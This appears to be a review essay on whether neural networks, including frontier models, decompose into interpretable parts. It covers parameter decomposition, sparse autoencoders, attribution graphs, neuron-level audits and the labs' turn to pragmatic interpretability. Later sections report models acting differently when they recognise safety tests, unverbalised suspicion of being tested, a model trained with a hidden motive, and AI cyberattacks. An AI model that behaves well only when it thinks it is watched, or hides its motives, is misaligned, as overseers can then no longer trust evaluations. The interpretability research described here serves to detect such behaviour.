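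Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tested an early version of the decomposition method on a network with a known two-step solution. The network had to find an earlier copy of a marker token and report the token that followed it. The method recovered both steps. But they warn that if the examples use only a small part of a network, the decomposition can write new computation into the unused parts and so describe a circuit the network never had.

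In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used a stricter ablation test to guard against this. For each token, an auxiliary network estimates which pieces the model needs. The researchers then weaken or remove the other pieces in random combinations and in combinations that an adversarial algorithm chooses to do the most damage. The model's predictions must stay close to the original ones.

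This catches units that cancel each other out. If one unit raises a score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it. The decomposition must therefore count both as necessary.

The method found about 10,000 pieces in use in a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. An average of 205 of them, or about 2%, were necessary for any one token. When a language model judged how well the inputs for each piece belonged together, the pieces received scores similar to those of transcoder features.

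The number of pieces also depended little on the tool's capacity. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the maximum number of pieces eightfold, the method used between about 6,500 and 7,000 by one count, while the number of active transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. This is some of the best evidence that the pieces reflect the network, although the method still rewards sparsity. The description is also incomplete, since with only the necessary pieces the model predicted about as well as it had after 8 to 12% of its original training.

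Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, took a less compute-intensive approach, approximating a dense weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones. At equal loss, their circuits typically needed fewer connections than circuits from transcoders, including in a model with 27 billion parameters. Exact factorisations without sparsity did not explain this advantage. The method therefore imposes some of the sparsity it finds, although the good fit shows that the dense weights can be described this way. Applying the method to random matrices would help show how much of the fit depends on what the model learned.

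### Six pieces or 150?

Bushnaq and colleagues also measured how much the stricter test changes a circuit. Given "The princess lost", their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Ordinary pruning found six pieces that raised that probability to 0.895. The pieces formed two simple pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other using the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun.

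The six-piece circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain. When the adversarial algorithm chose which pieces outside the circuit to remove, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Pruning with the stricter test kept 150 pieces, including nearly all of the original six, and the probability under attack was 0.443. The small circuit contained two real pathways but left out the parts that stop other pathways from producing different answers.

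The same happened when the model had to close an angle bracket. Ordinary pruning kept 14 pieces, while the stricter test kept 158. Gao and colleagues' 12-node quotation circuit may also omit some supporting computation, since they tested it with average activations, which they acknowledge is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. However, the two results are not directly comparable because the models and the kinds of parts differ.

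The pieces can be useful even without a full explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one piece that was active at the start of text emoticons, and the model then tended to complete them as surprised faces. The edit had limited effects elsewhere, which suggests that this part of the network is decomposable. However, they chose this edit because it looked easy, and ordinary finetuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects.

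Under the stricter test, the decomposition withstood about 20 steps of adversarial search fairly well, but after 320 steps the model's predictions bore little relation to the original ones. Some of this damage may come from many tiny effects that never add up in normal use, so Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a good decomposition has to survive every attack. They haven't settled how much it should survive, and a stricter standard would make the same model look less sparse.

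## Should frontier models be expected to stay decomposable?

Frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time, are far larger than most of the networks discussed so far. They also learn from text, code and images whose generative structure nobody knows. The claim that they will stay decomposable can mean three different things:

- Their activations or weights will still divide into parts that researchers can study and alter separately.
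- Only a few of those parts will matter on any one input.
- People will be able to name the parts.

Evidence that a model has separate parts, that it uses only a few of them at a time, or that people can name them is not evidence for the other two. The small transformers that tracked five hidden processes represented each process in its own subspace but used all the subspaces on nearly every input. A model could also use only a few separate parts at a time without people having a word for any of them.

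### Reasons for optimism

A model's limited width is a reason to expect separate parts, because tracking independent things separately takes far fewer dimensions than tracking every combination of them. Larger models are wider, but the number of combinations grows much faster than width. The argument is weaker where things strongly affect one another, and it doesn't show how many parts are in use at once or whether people can name them.

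Optimists can also point out that researchers have found legible features in each larger model they have examined. In its interpretability series, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic reported such features in a one-layer transformer in 2023 and in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024, then published studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. These results show that larger models have legible features, but not that the legible share stays the same as models grow. Researchers can find thousands of features they can name and leave millions unexamined, and SAEs find some legible features even in random transformers.

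Whether people could name the rest is partly a philosophical question. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call a concept *alien* if a model's behaviour depends on it and nobody could translate it into human terms. A merely unfamiliar concept isn't alien, because people could learn it from a good explanation. The strong version of their *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is that people can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it.

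Both versions apply only to intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. The idea resembles one from the physicist David Deutsch and relies on an analogy with computers. Any universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine if it has enough time and memory. Perhaps people could likewise understand any intelligence in the class, given enough time, good explanations and tools to help them remember and think.

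Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on at least the weak version of the principle, but they don't argue that the principle is true. If people can't understand most of what matters in a model, the field can't explain models to anyone, and researchers who hoped to make AI safer this way should consider doing something else.

That conclusion goes a little too far, because a separate part can be useful without a name. If some unnamed feature had been active before each of a model's past failures, engineers could monitor or suppress it. The analogy with computers also ignores time. A slow machine can simulate a fast one and still take centuries to finish, so the strong principle could be true even if the explanations took too long for anyone to read.

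### Reasons for pessimism

Some of the pessimists' evidence comes from the same studies. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest SAE had 34 million features, about 65% of which never became active. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the study found features for only about 60% of them. It estimated that an SAE would need roughly a billion working features to have one for something mentioned once in a billion tokens. Frontier models know many things that rarely come up, so a dictionary could keep growing for a long time without being complete.

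The reconstructions were also incomplete. The study's three SAEs used fewer than 300 features per token on average and left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Omissions like this can make a model's predictions much worse. When OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation (*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition of a far smaller model worsened its predictions by a similar amount.

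Rare features probably account for some of the residue, but perhaps not all of it. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear map could predict about half of an SAE's error from the original activations. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. If the residue were just a collection of unrelated rare features, we would expect it to be less predictable.

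*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, 2025) argues more generally that complex systems such as brains and the weather can't usually be reduced to a few simple mechanisms, and that a model that takes up terabytes is unlikely to have an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. It recommends starting from larger patterns in a model's representations instead of from the model's smallest parts.

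Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument gives strong reason to doubt that one person could hold a complete explanation of a model in mind, but it doesn't show that the model lacks separate parts. Simon argued that complex systems are often nearly decomposable. A weather forecast, for example, divides the atmosphere into cells that directly affect only their neighbours, although a list of cells would explain a storm poorly. Genetics somewhat supports Hendrycks and Hiscott, since thousands of weak effects can together matter more than a few strong ones.

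Frontier models also increasingly work as parts of larger systems, with tools and other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that analysing each model separately may not explain how such a system behaves, just as studying one bird may not explain a flock. Even a successful decomposition of a model could therefore leave much of the system's behaviour unexplained.

### How much attribution graphs cover

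Anthropic's *attribution graphs*, published in 2025, are the best-known attempt to trace the steps of a computation in a commercial model. SAE features are awkward for this purpose. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain, each feature typically combines a very large number of units, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit of such features can become too large to analyse. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder instead:

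1. The researchers train the transcoder to reproduce the outputs of all the model's MLP blocks from sparse features.
2. They run the model on one prompt, record which features are active, and freeze the attention patterns.
3. They add whatever the transcoder got wrong on that prompt as separate *error nodes*, so that the combined system gives exactly the model's output.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the output, and delete the least influential ones.
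5. They group similar features by hand, then alter those features in the original model to check the graph's predictions.

*Circuit Tracing* reports that the replacement model, without the corrections in steps 2 and 3, gave the same output as the original in about half of cases. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million features. The researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they thought even the successful graphs showed only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

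Neither figure measures how much of Haiku is decomposable. A bigger or better transcoder might match the model more often, and a readable graph can still leave out steps the model takes. The researchers themselves judged what counted as "satisfying insight", mostly on short prompts with definite answers, so the share could be lower for long conversations. Freezing attention also hides why the model moves information from one place to another, though Anthropic has since published a way to add this to the graphs.

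The interventions are better evidence. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" became active before Haiku began the second line of the couplet. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead. The planned rhyme is therefore a part that people can name and alter separately. In 2026 Anthropic used a very different tool, described below, on the larger Claude Opus 4.6 and found that this model also planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". Agreement between such different tools makes it less likely that the plan is an artifact of either one.

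### Counting characters along a curve

Some features don't lie along single directions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), another Anthropic study, examined how Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text wrapped to a fixed width. Haiku receives tokens, not characters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths.

The researchers averaged the activations at each character position in a line of text, from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for about 95% of their variation. The curve is a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping the counts easy to tell apart. A straight line would need only one dimension but make nearby counts hard to tell apart, while giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

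Haiku has a similar curve for the width of the line. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two match best when the count is a certain distance short of the width. Several heads with different offsets together estimate the number of characters left. The model represents this number and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a simple threshold can compare them. For example, if the lines are 40 characters wide and the current one has reached 35, "elephant" doesn't fit in the remaining five characters and has to go on the next line.

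A sparse dictionary describes the same curve with a family of features, each active over a range of counts. Only a few are active at once and people can name them, but the list makes one continuous quantity look like many separate parts. Curved features are therefore stronger evidence against sparse dictionaries as a full description of frontier models than against decomposability, because the character count has its own small subspace, which researchers could name and alter. But they knew what to look for, since anyone can count the characters in a line. A curve for a quantity that nobody had thought of would be much harder to recognise.

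### A return to single units

Some researchers now think that learned dictionaries created much of the difficulty. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most of a network's own units are legible and that the early evidence for superposition was misread. He had helped to produce some of that evidence, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

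The best-known example was a unit in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the unit responds to a V shape that both share. If so, the unit only looked like an arbitrary mixture because researchers described it in terms of cats and cars.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the units in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% of those in the improved version's last layer were. This is good evidence that architecture affects legibility. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. Smaller versions had units for broader categories, such as cars in general, while larger ones had units for particular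 kinds of car.

For language models, Cammarata counts a unit's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Three years earlier, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of units interpretable in an older model.

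These figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks units often pick up new triggers by association, as when a unit that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". But people can find a chain of associations between almost any two things, so descriptions of what a unit does need testing on new text.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, ran such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). AI agents described units, and another model used the descriptions to predict the units' behaviour.

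- It could tell passages that activated a unit from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because a description such as "mentions Colorado" would be enough for a unit that tracks that word.
- It could simulate strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the model undid 73% of the damage from deleting the unit, measured against the most that could be undone. This test is harder and more informative, since the simulated values had to work inside the model.
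- Agents could write text that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also had most of the effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some units have several unrelated functions.

To test how few units matter at once, they also set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's expert subnetworks to zero, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. But the number of units left also matters, because even a small share of a very large model can be more than anyone could read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the increase in loss within the same 2.9%.

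| Family of dense models | Parameters in the smallest and largest | Units needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

As the models grew, the share of units they used at a time fell, from 37.9 to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number rose. Larger models are therefore sparser only in relative terms. At ten seconds per unit, a person would need 33 days without a break to read the 286,000 units for one token. AI agents could read them much faster, but a person would then have to trust the agents' summaries.

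Some of the sparsity may also come from how mixture-of-experts models sort their input. A router chooses which subnetworks process each token, so a unit receives only certain kinds of token and looks selective as a result. In two such models, the units looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead. The Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied may differ, because its router depends less on which token it receives. In that model, the share of units needed rose from 7.8% to about 18% when inneratom-ai counted a subnetwork that is always on. Ranking all the units together instead of layer by layer lowered the share to 12%.

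Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each unit adds to a model's output instead of what activates it. One unit in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the writer of the Gospel of John. The inputs are unrelated, but the unit has the same effect in both cases. A unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many units, though most of those units were related to the fact. Knowledge in this model is therefore spread across many units but still partly interpretable.

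Critics doubt how far these results go. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the hard problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so both could be right. People can describe most of a model's units without knowing how thousands of them together produce an answer.

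### What the laboratories do now

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal of interpretability research to an extremely accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal how a model works, and he thought recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track. Two leading laboratories have since moved away from that goal.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its turn from ambitious reverse engineering to pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing problems that matter for AI safety and measuring progress on them directly (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave two examples that had influenced the team.

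Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's safety tests, apparently because it could tell that they were tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted that difference from the model's activations, Claude stopped treating the scenarios as tests, and they could measure its behaviour again. This didn't require a complete decomposition, but it shows that at least one part of a frontier model, its awareness of being tested, was separate enough to alter with a single direction.

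The other example was the team's own work on SAEs, which took up most of 2024. SAEs were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. This finding is about usefulness, since a dictionary could list a model's true parts and still detect a particular concept less well than a method trained to detect it.

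Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim for a full understanding of models by breaking them into interpretable components. It now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and studying models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that the team has had to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI models on people and systems. Another is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

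These reasons are about urgency, and a team could set aside full decomposition because it is slow, even if it would eventually work. The change is still weak evidence that decomposition has proved harder than Amodei hoped, since a team close to finishing would have had less reason to stop. The loss of written reasoning also makes decomposition more important, because written reasoning divides a long computation into readable steps. As models do more of the work internally, researchers have to find those steps in the activations.

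*Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), are one of the new methods. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The two train together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. An SAE does the same with a list of features in place of the text.

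Anthropic used NLAs to test Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the NLA texts showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this down. They showed such signs on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. In another experiment, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. It succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% without them.

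An NLA doesn't divide a model into parts, so its success is not evidence that the model is decomposable. Anthropic warns that its texts sometimes describe things that were not in the conversation, and that claims about a model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about its input. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that it doesn't explicitly reward texts for being interpretable or faithful, and they checked their main findings with independent methods. A text might help rebuild an activation just by summarising what the model has read. Even so, the texts became more informative during training in all three models tested, including Opus 4.6, which suggests that words can capture a good deal of what a frontier model represents.

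Another new tool, the *J-lens*, is more relevant to whether a model has separate parts. It reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present preliminary results for an improved version that uses a single linear map for each layer. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. If a linear map can read out a concept, the concept has a direction in the activations, and researchers can test whether changing the activations along that direction changes the model's answer. But the J-lens only reads out concepts that people already have words for, so researchers can't use it to measure how much of a model's computation depends on other concepts.
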